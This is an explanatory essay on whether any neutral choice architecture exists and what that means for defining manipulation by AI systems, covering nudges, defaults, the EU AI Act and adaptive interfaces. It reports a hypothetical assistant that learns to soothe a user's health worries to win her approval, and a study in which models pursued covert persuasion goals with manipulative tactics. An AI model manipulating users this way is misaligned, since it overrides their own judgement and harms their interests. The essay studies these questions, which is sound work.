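# The argument that no neutral choice architecture exists, applied to AI systems

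## Choice architecture, and why definitions of manipulation need a baseline

Choice architecture is how someone sets out options for a person to choose from, including which option takes effect if the person does nothing, how each one is worded, and which comes first. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought the term into use in their book *Nudge* (2008). They defined a nudge as any feature of the choice architecture that "alters people's behavior in a predictable way" without removing any options or significantly changing economic incentives (quoted in *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children*, 2023).

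Defenders of nudging hold that choice architecture is inevitable, since options have to be presented somehow. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) calls this their "master argument" and disputes it. The claim makes it harder to say when an AI system manipulates its users, because many definitions of manipulation use what a person would have chosen without the system's influence as a baseline. If every way of presenting options has an influence, that baseline may not exist.

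### Defaults, framing and order

Here, an arrangement is one way of presenting a given set of options, and the choice architect is the person, firm or system that chooses it. Arrangements can differ in many respects, but three come up often.

A default is what happens if the chooser does nothing or gives no instruction. The standard example is pension enrolment. Madrian and Shea (2001), cited in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), found that automatic enrolment in US retirement plans raised participation among new hires from 49% to 86%. Employees could join or stay out under either system, and the only change was what happened if they did nothing. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) ranks the effect of defaults among the most robust in the literature and cites organ donation, where participation is markedly higher when consent is the default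 than when people have to opt in.

Framing is how someone words a given set of facts or options. A doctor can describe a treatment by the share of patients who survive it or the share who die. Both descriptions give the same information, but McNeil and colleagues found in 1982 that patients are much more likely to consent when they hear the survival rate.

The order of options can also affect choices, though this is easier to overlook because a list seems only to present them. Some name has to come first on a ballot, and a voter with no strong view may choose the first acceptable candidate.

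An arrangement influences people when it changes what they choose, believe or prefer, compared with some stated alternative. Influence in this sense requires no intention, whereas a choice architect who steers people selects an arrangement in order to bring about a particular choice. An official who lists candidates alphabetically may well influence a few voters without steering anyone.

### The same features in AI systems

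Social media platforms and online shops use recommender systems, programs that choose items for each user and put them in order. Some item has to come first, and on a phone the first few may be all the user sees. *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* (2020) treats these systems as choice architecture and reports a definition of digital nudging that covers the form and content of information as well as buttons and menus. According to *Shaping Collaborations with Algorithms* (2024), users often do not perceive how such nudges work, and a nudge that benefits the organisation behind it may not benefit the user.

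A chatbot faces the doctor's problem with every answer. If a user asks about an operation, the reply can state that 90 patients in 100 survive or that 10 in 100 die, but it has to choose some wording to convey the risk. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) gives further cases. When a user asks for the "most important" political questions, the topics in the reply can become an anchor, a starting point that influences later judgement. Leaving out relevant facts also directs the user's attention to what remains.

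An AI assistant also sets defaults when its user leaves details unspecified. If a user asks it to book a flight to Lisbon on Friday and says nothing about price, airline, baggage or departure time, the assistant will decide all four. A default of this kind can have more influence than one on a pension form, because the user may never learn that there was a choice. It can also be hard to say who the choice architect is. It could be the company that trained the model or the firm that built a product on it. *A Mechanism-Based Approach* allows that the model itself can be the choice architect, by framing the options in its output so that they look more or less desirable.

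### Why the definitions compare

The same paper rates altering the choice environment as carrying some inherent harm, because it can bypass a person's reasoning. It also accepts that any conversation, with a human or a machine, requires structuring information. Structuring information therefore cannot be enough to count as manipulation, or every sentence would be manipulative. One natural way to narrow the definition is to ask whether the arrangement led the person to choose, believe or want something they otherwise would not have.

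*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) says that anyone who claims an AI system influenced a human must answer the question "relative to what?" In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant, whose training rewards it for her future satisfaction, has learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied. She approves if asked at the end, though her earlier self would have been horrified. Her final state alone does not reveal whether the assistant manipulated her. Judging that also seems to require some account of how her wants would have developed without the assistant. The paper defines influence relative to this baseline, which it specifies by assuming an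 inaction policy under which the system always does nothing.

Not every definition has this form. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) sort existing notions of manipulation along four axes: whether the system had an incentive to change people, whether it acted with something like intent, whether the people were unaware of the attempt, and whether it harmed them. A researcher can study the first three, up to a point, without knowing what anyone would have done otherwise. But definitions still tend to depend on that comparison. The paper quotes Susser and colleagues' phrase "intentionally and covertly influencing" someone's decisions, which implies a comparison with what the person would otherwise have decided. For harm, the paper draws on a definition by Richens and colleagues, under which an action harms a person if and only if she would have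 been better off, on balance, had it not taken place.

To say whether, and how far, someone was influenced, researchers have to pick a baseline to compare the outcome with. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, the baseline was reading information cards. The paper reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. About two thirds of the participants talked with an AI model that had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one version the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, and in the other they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. The remaining third read the cards instead. The researchers then divided the odds of each outcome in the AI groups by the odds among the card readers, so a ratio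 of 1 means the outcome was equally likely in both.

However, the researchers had also selected the cards to favour one option, just as they had instructed the model to argue for one side. This design is sensible for finding out what a conversation adds to one-sided reading material, but it means that the ratios do not measure distance from an uninfluenced state. In the health studies, the model without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing leanings less often than the cards did. This does not show that the model left people to their own judgement, since it may have pushed them less effectively than the cards did. With balanced cards, the ratio might have been above 1 even if the model had behaved the same way.

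Akbulut and colleagues also used a measure that needs no such baseline, counting manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in the model's replies about public policy. They found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when they told the model to use them and in 8.8% when they did not. But the frequency of these tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds. Counting tactics is useful for judging a system's behavior, but on this evidence it is a poor substitute for measuring the effect on people.

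### "Otherwise" in the EU AI Act

The European Union has written a comparison of this kind into law. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques whose aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour. The prohibition applies only if the technique appreciably weakens people's ability to make an informed choice, and so leads them to a decision "that they would not have otherwise taken", in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added two other prohibitions to the article but did not change this wording.

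The meaning of "otherwise" matters a great deal, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, interpret it differently in different passages. The explanation of manipulative techniques compares the person with someone who was not subjected to them. The passage on deceptive chatbots compares the person with someone who never dealt with the AI system or saw the deceptive content. In the passage that separates manipulation from lawful persuasion, the baseline is what people would have decided if they were "fully aware of the influences at play". The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the authoritative interpretation is up to the Court of Justice of the European Union, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains on its guidance page, *Prohibited practices*.

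The Commission lightens the burden of proof. Following EU consumer law, an authority only has to show that a technique was likely to change someone's decision, not that it did. For practices that affect a group, the standard is an average member of that group. That standard is modelled on the "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Courts determine this consumer's typical reaction by judgement, not statistics. A regulator may therefore not need a survey, but it still needs some view of what a typical person would have decided without the technique. The guidelines also cite Court of Justice rulings that even accurate information can mislead through its presentation, and that the definition of an average consumer leaves room for cognitive biases.

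### Two savings plans

In an example with invented numbers, a bank's AI assistant offers customers two savings plans, A and B. One plan is pre-selected, and customers can switch with a single tap. The bank tries both arrangements on large groups of similar customers and finds that 80% take A when it is pre-selected, compared with 35% when B is pre-selected.

Neither figure necessarily shows how many customers would have taken A uninfluenced. The 80% comes from customers who found A already chosen for them, which may have raised the figure, and the 35% comes from customers who found B already chosen, which may have lowered it.

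Write x for the missing percentage. Pre-selecting A then raised A's share by 80 − x points, and pre-selecting B lowered it by x − 35 points. Add the two and x drops out:

(80 − x) + (x − 35) = 45

The experiment measures the combined effect of the two defaults, but not how much each contributed. If x is 80, pre-selecting A had no effect on A's share, and pre-selecting B lowered it by 45 points. If x is 35, pre-selecting A raised A's share by 45 points, and pre-selecting B had no effect. Using the midpoint, 57.5, assumes that both defaults have equally strong effects, which may be false. Customers who lean towards A may care less about the choice than those who lean towards B, and so be more easily swayed by a default. x could also lie outside the range between the two figures. For example, if both screens described A more favourably than B, even 35 could be too high. Testing more customers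 would make the 80% and 35% figures more precise, but it would not determine x.

Suppose the bank earns more from A, pre-selects it for that reason, and a customer complains. A single pre-selected plan would presumably fall short of the AI Act's thresholds for impairment and harm, but the Commission's three readings of "otherwise" can still be applied to it. One reading removes the technique, here the tick next to A, and something has to replace it. If that is a tick next to B, the answer is 35%. If it is a screen with no tick, the answer is a third figure, and one plan still comes first on the screen. Another reading removes the assistant, which leaves the customer with a paper form that has its own order and wording, or perhaps with no savings plan. The last reading, full awareness, keeps the tick and adds a notice about it, and the bank must also choose how to word that notice.

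Using customers' earlier selves as the baseline has two problems. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that people change without anyone manipulating them, often for the better, as when a news feed keeps them informed. In the bank's case, customers also have no view on A and B until they hear of them, and they can only hear of them in some order and in some words.

So the bank and the customer can agree on every observation and still disagree about whether the pre-selection moved 45 customers in 100 or none. To settle this, they would need an arrangement whose result can properly count as the baseline, x. The first question is whether any such arrangement exists. If none does, a charge of manipulation that depends on comparison with x needs something else in place of that comparison.

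## The case that no arrangement is free of influence

The best-known argument that no arrangement is free of influence uses the example of a cafeteria. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, imagine a director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could arrange the food to make customers best off, arrange it at random, try to make them as obese as possible, or give them what she thinks they would choose on their own. Opponents of paternalism, which here means influencing people for their own good, would favour the last option. Sunstein and Thaler reply that this is harder than it looks, because if the order significantly affects what customers take, they have no "true" preference among those foods for the director to follow.

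### Carolyn's choices

In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein (2008) imagine Carolyn, who directs food services for hundreds of city schools. As an experiment, she puts desserts first in some schools and last in others, and places either French fries or carrot sticks at eye level. These changes raise or lower consumption of many items by as much as 25 percent. Because the experiment is fictional, the figure illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it.

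Her friends suggest that she could arrange the food to make the students best off, choose the order at random, try to match what the students would pick on their own, favour the suppliers who offer the largest bribes, or maximise profits. Thaler and Sunstein recommend the first option. However, choosing at random and matching what the students would pick on their own both seem to avoid influencing their choices.

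Thaler and Sunstein grant that a random order is "in one sense neutral", but some schools would then by chance have less healthy diets than others, which Carolyn could easily have prevented. In *Libertarian Paternalism*, a 2008 talk, Thaler added that a director who randomises to avoid influence is fooling herself, because a random order still influences children compared with some other order. Carolyn cannot observe what the children would pick on their own, because the experiment showed that their picks depend on the layout, and every cafeteria has a layout.

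Thaler and Sunstein therefore claim that there is no such thing as a "neutral" design. They compare Carolyn to the architect of a new academic building, who has to put the bathrooms somewhere and thereby affects which colleagues run into each other. These effects can be unintended. An employer that pays staff every two weeks for purely administrative reasons may lead them to save more than they would on monthly pay, because two months of the year bring a third pay cheque.

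Sunstein and Thaler make the same case about pensions in their 2003 article. An employer that enrols only the staff who ask to join still influences the others, because it has set their default contribution at 0 percent of earnings. They count requiring every employee to answer yes or no, with no default, as another arrangement that influences people. Some employees would rather not have to choose, and studies found that the requirement produces more enrolment than an opt-in rule and less than automatic enrolment.

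### Older roots in law

American lawyers had argued along these lines for decades. Sunstein and Thaler quote a 1972 article on car accidents by Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed, who wrote that when the victim has to bear the loss, this is not "because God so ordained it" but because the state has given the injurer a right not to pay and will enforce it.

Sunstein had used the idea well before he wrote about nudges. *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (Bernstein, 2003) summarises his 1987 article on the early twentieth century, when the US Supreme Court struck down laws on working hours and minimum wages. According to Sunstein, the judges' main error was to treat markets under the common law as natural, and so as the baseline for judging state action, although law had created those markets too. *The Partial Constitution* (Sunstein, 1993) argues that the constitutional law of its own day made a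 similar error by treating the status quo as neutral and any departure from it as partisan. Sunstein's 2003 article with Thaler cites a separate 1993 article of his for the claim that people's preferences may not exist before a planner acts.

The legal argument does not settle the question about baselines for influence, though. Sunstein was asking what needs justifying, and an unjustified state of affairs can still be a good point to measure from. For example, a tenant can work out how much the rent went up even if the old rent was unfair.

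### The argument in steps

Put as premises and a conclusion, the inevitability argument runs as follows.

1. Anyone who offers people options has to present them in some arrangement.
2. Every arrangement influences what some people choose.
3. So anyone who offers people options influences what some of them choose.
4. A feature that every available arrangement shares is no objection to any one of them.
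5. So influence as such is no objection to an arrangement.

The second premise is empirical, and its defenders state it with some care. Thaler and Sunstein offer "everything matters" as a rule of thumb, and confine the claim that influence is unavoidable to "many situations". Some people will choose the same thing whatever the arrangement. Kelly points out in *Libertarian paternalism, utilitarianism, and justice* that a customer who firmly wants a cheeseburger and fries can still have them wherever Carolyn puts the salad.

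Sunstein's later defences apply the argument beyond cafeterias. Sunstein (2015), in *The Ethics of Nudging*, holds that people can reasonably object to particular nudges, but that it is pointless to object to nudging or choice architecture as such, since even the weather nudges. Sunstein (2016), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, adds that television viewers are more likely to pick channel 2 or 3 than channel 150 or 200, even though switching takes almost no effort. He also points to contract law, much of which consists of defaults that apply unless the parties agree otherwise. In the same essay he accepts that choice architects can aspire to "important kinds of neutrality", for example among religions or political views. By 2018, in *Misconceptions about nudges*, his claim was that "a great deal of nudging is inevitable". A government with a website or a law of contract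 cannot avoid nudging, but it can decide whether to run a campaign against distracted driving.

### What exactly is inevitable

Thaler and Sunstein have called several things "inevitable". Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, distinguish four: paternalism, nudging, choice architecture and the influence of context.

Paternalism is avoidable, because Carolyn can arrange the cafeteria to maximise profits or in return for bribes, and neither is an attempt to do the students good. Sunstein and Thaler's 2003 article makes paternalism look inevitable only by broadening the definition. They first define a policy as paternalistic if it attempts to make choosers better off, but when they argue that there is no alternative to paternalism, they mean any intervention "that affects what people choose". Kelly notes that they dropped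 the claim in *Nudge* and said instead that nudges are inevitable.

Ivanković and Moles think nudging is avoidable too. They read *Nudge* as requiring that a nudge be easy to resist and serve the chooser's own ends, so anyone who can avoid paternalism can avoid nudging. Many writers now use the word more broadly, to include defaults that benefit others, such as those that make people organ donors. Carolyn could avoid nudging even in this broader sense by moving the desserts so far away that fetching one becomes a real burden, because her influence would then be too hard to resist to count as a nudge.

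Whether choice architecture is inevitable depends on how it is defined. Thaler and Sunstein use the term for any way of presenting options, which makes it inevitable by the first premise. Ivanković and Moles keep it for environments that someone has deliberately modified, knowing how this will affect behaviour. They argue that even this narrower kind becomes unavoidable for an architect who can predict the effects of every alternative, including leaving things as they are.

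That leaves the influence of context, which affects people whether or not anyone designed it. Ivanković and Moles say it is true that this influence is inevitable, "but trivially so", because opponents of nudging have never denied it; they object to deliberate design.

The inevitability of influence also does not show what anyone should aim at. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that choice architects should make people better off, but Kelly objects that evidence about framing is purely descriptive and cannot supply a goal. In his example, a cafeteria director in Ohio has one prominent spot and must fill it with either sea bass flown in from Chile or a local egg salad. The fish is better for her customers' health, and the egg salad is better for the environment. She can use behavioural science to predict how many people will take each dish, but not to decide whether health or the environment should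 take priority.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A point that both sides of the nudging debate accept may still matter to a definition of manipulation that needs a baseline. How much it matters depends on which of three claims the argument supports:

- every arrangement affects choice;
- no arrangement has a special claim to be the baseline;
- all arrangements influence people equally.

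The first claim needs little evidence. In the example of the bank's two savings plans, plan A's share was 80% or 35%, depending on the default. Any third arrangement, such as a screen with nothing selected, must give a result that differs from at least one of these. So whenever two arrangements give different results, every possible arrangement influences choice compared with some other. This would be true even of an imaginary screen that recorded exactly what each customer wanted. Its result could properly serve as the baseline, yet it would still "influence" customers compared with at least one of the other two, so the first claim cannot rule out a baseline.

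Sunstein and Thaler describe a real case in which one default seems to be a better baseline than the other for measuring influence. A change in tax law let employees pay for parking at work out of untaxed income. The University of Chicago switched everyone to the new system unless they objected, though it could instead have asked employees to return a form to enroll. Parking cost as much as $1,200 a year, and apparently every employee was better off with the switch. Yet Sunstein and Thaler suspect that if a form had been required, many professors, probably including themselves, would have lost it and gone on paying more. Each default influences the outcome compared with the other. But there is little doubt about which outcome the employees wanted, so it is a reasonable baseline for measuring how many people would have missed out because of the form.

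A simple example contradicts the third claim, that all arrangements influence people equally. Suppose 40 students in 100 take fruit under one cafeteria layout, 42 under a second and 70 under a third. Each layout affects choice compared with the other two, but replacing the first with the second changes the total by 2 students, while replacing it with the third changes it by 30. Equal influence may seem plausible because people usually compare only two arrangements. If 80% of customers end up with an option under one default and 35% under another, the gap is 45 points whichever default one starts from. But the two defaults influence customers equally only if the uninfluenced figure is the midpoint, 57.5%, so someone who thinks no such figure exists cannot consistently claim that their influence is equal.

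Sunstein and Thaler come close to this mistake when they write that neither opt-in nor automatic enrolment in pensions can be more objectionable as meddling than the other, because both alter choices. That does not follow, since one plan could alter choices far more than the other, or by worse means. Their conclusion may still be right, but the better reason for it is that employees can easily leave either plan.

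An arrangement made without any behavioural aim can influence people more than a designed one. Ivanković and Moles describe a food layout that an earlier manager put together with no such aim, in which customers who want a balanced diet cannot resist the desserts. Rearranging the food could weaken that temptation.

### Permitting nudges and denying a baseline

The argument has two uses, and only the second bears directly on what manipulation is. The first is to show that nudging is permissible. If Carolyn will influence the children whatever she does, nobody can fault her merely for influencing them. This use requires no view about what the children would have eaten without her influence. It also leaves open whether she manipulates them, since a Carolyn who takes bribes has to choose a layout just as an honest one does.

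The argument's second use is to deny that there is an uninfluenced choice to compare with. Thaler and Sunstein ask what it could mean to find out what students would choose "on their own". In the 2003 article they write that if employees have no stable preferences and the default determines their choices, it is meaningless to ask what most of them would do. If that is right, a law about decisions that people "would not have otherwise taken" relies on a comparison that can't be made in such cases.

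This use needs the extra premise that people lack a settled preference that a suitable arrangement could reveal. The best evidence for it in the 2003 article comes from researchers who wanted to measure people's values without affecting them. They asked how much people would pay to reduce their risk on the roads, starting at £25 for one group and £75 for another, and hoped the starting figure would make little difference. For a cut of 4 in 100,000 in the annual risk of death, the most the £25 group would pay was £149, while the least the £75 group would pay was £232. The two ranges do not overlap, so it is hard to see which figure would represent people's own valuation.

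However, few people have ever had to put a price on such a small risk, and Sunstein and Thaler do not claim that all preferences depend on framing. They say that hardly anyone wants to save 99 percent of their income and that framing is unlikely to change this.

Sunstein and Thaler also offer four explanations of why defaults and framing work. People may take a default as a hint about what sensible people do, never get round to changing it, value a thing more because it is already theirs, or have no clear preference to compete with the default. They remark that the choice among these explanations "does not greatly matter" for their purposes. That seems right for whether nudges are permissible, but the choice matters a great deal for whether a baseline exists. The professor who loses the parking form knows that she would like to pay less. Her inertia hides this preference, but someone could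 discover it by asking her. But if a person has no preference, asking may create one.

Thaler and Sunstein also need a baseline. They want nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves", and say that people often make decisions they would not have made with full attention, complete information and complete self-control. This compares what people do with what they would otherwise have done, and it resembles the "fully aware" reading of the EU AI Act. To choose a default for staff who forget to select their benefits, Thaler and Sunstein ask what reflective employees would want, and guess that few would want to lose heavily subsidised health insurance. They cannot consistently treat every question about what people would otherwise choose as meaningless. Their position makes more sense if they mean only choices on which people have no settled view, which may well include the choice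 between the bank's two savings plans.

### When every user gets a different cafeteria

Carolyn must choose one layout per school. Susser (2019), in *Invisible Influence*, asks what would happen if the cafeteria were different for each person who walked in. He points out that websites and apps already work this way, because they can change both the options and their framing for each user and on each visit. He calls such systems adaptive choice architectures. Software like this dates from the late 1990s, but companies now have far more data about each user and better tools for analysing it. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls the result "hypernudges".

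Both premises about influence still hold for AI systems that tailor what each user sees, since they have to show each user something, but more of their influence is optional. Suppose a bank has two screens, one that pre-selects plan A and one that calls it the most popular plan. Out of 100 customers, 30 would take A only with the first screen, 20 only with the second, 25 with either and 25 with neither. Showing everyone the first screen leads 55 to take A, and showing everyone the second leads 45 to. A system that can tell the customers apart and show each one the screen that works gets 75. The bank could not avoid influencing its customers, but it could have shown them all the same screen, so the inevitability argument does not justify the 20 extra customers it gained by tailoring.

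Personalisation also means that researchers have to compare methods of selecting screens, rather than two fixed screens. For example, they could give half the customers the adaptive system and the other half the first screen, and they would find a difference of 20 points. Like the 45 points between the bank's two defaults, this is a difference between two influences, and it does not measure how far either is from no influence.

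Susser worries that people do not notice adaptation, though he does not think it is bad in itself. People using a familiar device attend to their task and not to the device, much as a carpenter attends to the nail and not the hammer. He defines manipulation as imposing a hidden influence on someone's decisions. One of his examples, from work by Sax and colleagues, is the fitness app Garmin Connect. When the app detected that a user had walked less than usual, it showed her a graph of the decline next to "10 Healthy Work Habits", one of which was a disguised advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. Researchers can establish that the advertisement was disguised without knowing what the user would otherwise have bought. The user would find it hard to notice that the app had picked the moment, because she sees only her own version of the screen.

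When an arrangement is continually revised, a person's response to the current version can also depend on earlier ones. Susser takes an example from Calo and Rosenblat about Uber, whose app used to show drivers a coloured map of demand with the exact extra fare available in each area. In October 2015 Uber removed the exact figures and kept the colours. Drivers had learned to follow the colours when the figures were shown, and Susser argues that the new map made use of that habit. A test of the two maps on new drivers, who had no such habit, could easily have missed the effect.

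## The reply that steering can be avoided even if influence cannot

Critics of nudging can accept that every cafeteria layout influences what people eat and still object to choosing a layout in order to change what they eat. They argue that this kind of steering differs morally from unintended influence because it puts customers under another person's control. A choice architect can avoid steering by choosing a layout for some other reason, such as cost.

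### Influence and control

Hausman and Welch made this objection in a 2010 essay, which Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*. By autonomy they mean the control people have over "their own evaluations and deliberation". A default barely affects what a person can choose, but it may push her towards one option without giving her a reason to take it, so her choice partly reflects the choice architect's tactics. Their extreme example is a government that makes television stations flash the subliminal message "Brush your teeth!" They suggest that this, if it worked, could threaten liberty more than punishing drivers who don't wear seat belts,. A reluctant driver has at least chosen to put the belt on, whereas the message would influence viewers with little part played by their judgement.

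Hausman and Welch accept that people's choices are influenced even when nobody designs the arrangement. They agree that the position of the dishes would affect some of Carolyn's students however she displayed them, and that shaping choices must be permissible where it is unavoidable. They also see no threat in cooling-off periods, which counteract hasty decisions without favouring any option. But they insist that even if people would have been just as strongly influenced without any design, calculated shaping "still imposes the will of one agent on another". Their objection therefore does not depend on the amount of influence.

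Grüne-Yanoff (2012) also emphasises intention, arguing that nudges are manipulative, first of all, because governments use them "with the intention of affecting people's choices" (quoted in Grill 2014, *Expanding the Nudge*). But the political theorist Martin Wilkinson (2013) thinks a nudge manipulates only if both the intention and the method are manipulative. A government that makes pensions opt-out may be happy for people to leave if they have good reasons, in which case it is not trying to control them. One that plans to regulate if nudging fails clearly wants a particular result. Wilkinson's example of method is his own water bill, which showed what an average family uses. Some people might cut back just to conform, but he took the figure as evidence of a leak and fixed it.

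Wilkinson adds that people can be manipulated into doing what they would have done anyway. If so, a charge of manipulation does not always need a baseline. Suppose a bank's assistant lies about plan B to a customer who had already settled on plan A. The lie doesn't change the customer's choice, but on Wilkinson's view it could still be manipulation. Measuring how much difference the lie made still requires a baseline, and so does the EU AI Act's prohibition, which applies only if the person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.

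Schmidt (2017), in *The power to nudge*, describes the critics' worry as one about "alien control", meaning power over citizens that they cannot control in return. On that view, it matters whether people can notice a nudge and do something about it, as well as whether anyone intended it.

Mitchell (2005) questions whether influence is inevitable. Ivanković and Moles quote his observation, based on two psychological studies from the 1990s, that "simply asking people to give reasons for their choices" can reduce framing effects. If he is right, how strongly an arrangement influences people depends partly on how carefully they think, and a choice architect can try to weaken that influence. However, reducing framing effects does not eliminate them, and a request for reasons is itself part of an arrangement.

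### Neutral aims and neutral effects

Political philosophers face a similar problem when they ask whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls distinguished three senses of neutrality. A procedure is neutral if people can justify it without appealing to moral values, or by appealing only to neutral ones such as impartiality. A state is neutral in aim if it does nothing intended to favour one way of life over another. It is neutral in effect if its policies do not make people more likely to adopt one way of life than another, or if it compensates for any such effect. Rawls claimed only neutrality of aim for his theory of justice.

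In choice architecture, a neutral procedure might be a rule that ignores what the options are, such as alphabetical order. Neutrality of aim means not trying to favour any option, and neutrality of effect means that the results favour none. The inevitability argument counts against neutrality of effect, because some option will probably do better under any given arrangement than under another. It does not count against neutrality of aim, which an official who lists candidates alphabetically still achieves.

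In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten defines neutrality of effect "relative to an appropriate baseline". If no arrangement can serve as the baseline, neutrality of effect is undefined as well as unattainable. Patten also thinks the standard is too strict, because even basic liberties fail it. They make it harder for boring and unpopular ways of life to survive than if the law locked people into them.

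Neutrality of aim has the opposite fault of allowing too much. Patten imagines legislators who have no view on whether the majority religion is true, but establish it because they expect this to make the state look more legitimate. Their aim is neutral between religions, yet most people would say the policy is not. Similarly, suppose a bank's software cannot leave a field blank and always ticks the first plan on the list, which happens to be A. Nobody at the bank wants to favour A, but customers who later regret having A may not find the screen neutral.

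Patten proposes a third kind, neutrality of treatment, which compares what the state gives each side, not how each side fares. A town that opens a field to every team sport treats softball and cricket alike, even if too few people want to play cricket to make up a game. Similarly, the bank could describe both plans in equal detail and the same type size without needing to know what customers would have chosen uninfluenced. But it cannot treat the plans equally in every respect, because even if it leaves both unticked, it cannot put both first.

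### Carolyn, Bill and James

Ivanković and Moles reply that the critics' distinction no longer holds once a choice architect knows enough. They first separate control over a layout from control over its effects. Anyone who runs a cafeteria controls its layout, in that they can change it. That person controls the layout's effects on behaviour only if they can also predict them, and critics of nudging worry about this second kind of control.

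In their version, Carolyn manages a single school cafeteria and can predict the effect of every layout, including the existing one. A customer who has read about such designs accuses her of manipulating him. She answers that she had to pick some layout and had a fairly good idea of what each would lead people to eat. Keeping the existing layout would also have meant knowingly choosing an outcome.

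Naïve Bill has spent a week at "Heuristics School" and can predict the effect of only one layout. If he uses it, the customer has a legitimate complaint, because Bill could have picked a layout whose effects he did not know. That layout would still have influenced people, but Bill would not have controlled how.

Next, suppose that Carolyn loses her job after a protest, and the remaining staff recreate almost the same layout without realising what it does. James, who knows as much as Carolyn, takes over and happily leaves the food where it is. Ivanković and Moles argue that the customer has as much, or as little, reason to complain about James as about Carolyn. So if a choice architect can reliably predict the results of every alternative, it makes little moral difference whether she changes an arrangement or leaves it alone, and what matters is which choices the arrangement promotes.

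The standard of prediction is fairly low. Carolyn must be able to predict roughly which option a change will help most and which it will hurt most, for her customers as a group, and she can sometimes be wrong. A prison warden who has only red and green paint, and good evidence that one colour calms prisoners and the other agitates them, meets the standard and needs no other expertise. But knowing the effects of most of the alternatives is not enough. Bridget, a manager who can predict the effects of several layouts but not all of them, is still in Bill's position because she too could choose a layout she does not understand.

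Defenders of the argument that no choice architecture is neutral think it is even stronger when no arrangement exists yet, as with a new building, because nobody can claim to have merely left things alone. The same applies to a chatbot's reply, which has no wording until the model produces it.

To answer Mitchell, they imagine that Carolyn puts up posters about how layouts affect choices and has her staff prompt students to think about their reasons. A student called Jeff pays attention for a while. Then he gets busy with exams and his social life, stops noticing the posters, and the layout affects him again. Even if he wanted to reflect on every choice, he could not, because his attention is limited and many other choice architects may be asking for it.

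This is a good answer to the suggestion that reflection could make choice architecture harmless in general. It is less effective for a single important decision, such as whether to have an operation, because people then have good reason to think carefully. It also doesn't rule out using reflection in research, where an experimenter needs people's full attention for only an hour.

### Foreseeing an effect and intending it

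The comparison between James and Carolyn combines the claim that leaving an arrangement alone is morally like changing it with the claim that foreseeing an effect is like intending it. The first claim is convincing when change is easy. James knows what the layout does and could rearrange the food, so the fact that someone else put it there is a poor excuse. Grill agrees that if changing an arrangement has no downside, keeping it needs as much justification as changing it.

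The second claim has weaker support. Ivanković and Moles cite experiments by Knobe (2003), in which people often judged a merely foreseen harm the same way as an intended one. But they acknowledge that people do not usually judge foreseen benefits this way, and a healthy layout is supposed to bring benefits. The experiments also concern how people perceive actions, which may not be a reliable guide to what is permissible. Ivanković and Moles quote Blumenthal-Barby's remark that once we know how arrangements affect choice, "intentionality is forced, in a sense". They leave open how much the difference between intending and foreseeing an effect matters in general, but doubt that it affects permissibility in these cases.

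A simple test suggests that steering differs from merely foreseeing an influence. An official lists candidates alphabetically, knowing that the first name gains a few votes. If new research showed that the last name gained them instead, she would keep the same list. A colleague who uses that list because he wants the first candidate to win would reverse it. Both officials foresee the same effect, but only the colleague is steering.

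Carolyn could therefore know the effect of every layout and still pick the cheapest. Grill gives the example of a park designer who wants "the most beauty for the buck". The designer may foresee that a Zen garden will encourage meditation, but if this plays no part in the decision, Grill expects critics of nudging to have no objection. So even an expert can have a neutral aim. This is hard to verify, though, because when two designs cost about the same and look equally good, the designer may secretly choose between them by their effect on behaviour.

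A neutral aim is not always a good defence either. Ivanković and Moles mention iron-supplemented food, which would help most customers but could seriously harm those with hemochromatosis, a condition in which iron builds up in the organs. A manager who knew this and gave the food the best spot because of its attractive packaging would still be responsible for the harm.

Others defend intentional influence directly. Grill sees nothing wrong with choosing one warning sign for a power station over another because it is more likely to make people careful. Hausman and Welch could reply that a warning sign gives people a reason to keep away, while the position of a dessert gives them no reason to choose it. Pedersen (2022), in *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices*, argues that because choice architects inevitably contribute to what others do, it is often up to them which behaviour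 to contribute to. On this view, Carolyn is deciding about her own contribution rather than substituting her judgement for the students'.

All these arguments are about what a choice architect is permitted to do. Ivanković and Moles say that their conclusion does not favour health over profit or any other goal. It also implies nothing about how far a layout moves people from what they would otherwise have chosen. James's layout is nearly identical to Carolyn's, so it has nearly the same influence compared with any third layout, whatever either of them intended. Ivanković and Moles's argument neither supplies a baseline for measuring that influence nor shows that there isn't one.

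### Can AI developers predict what their systems will do to people?

Ivanković and Moles mention AI only in a footnote, as something that might eliminate the choice architect's role in the distant future. Mills and Sætra (2022), in *The autonomous choice architect*, argue that AI systems already fill that role. On their account, a choice architect selects the design most likely to achieve a set objective, and software can do this without human oversight of each choice. One of their examples is Facebook's News Feed, which picked about 300 of some 1,500 posts a day for each user, according to a 2015 report. They hold that the people who design and control such systems remain responsible for the influence.

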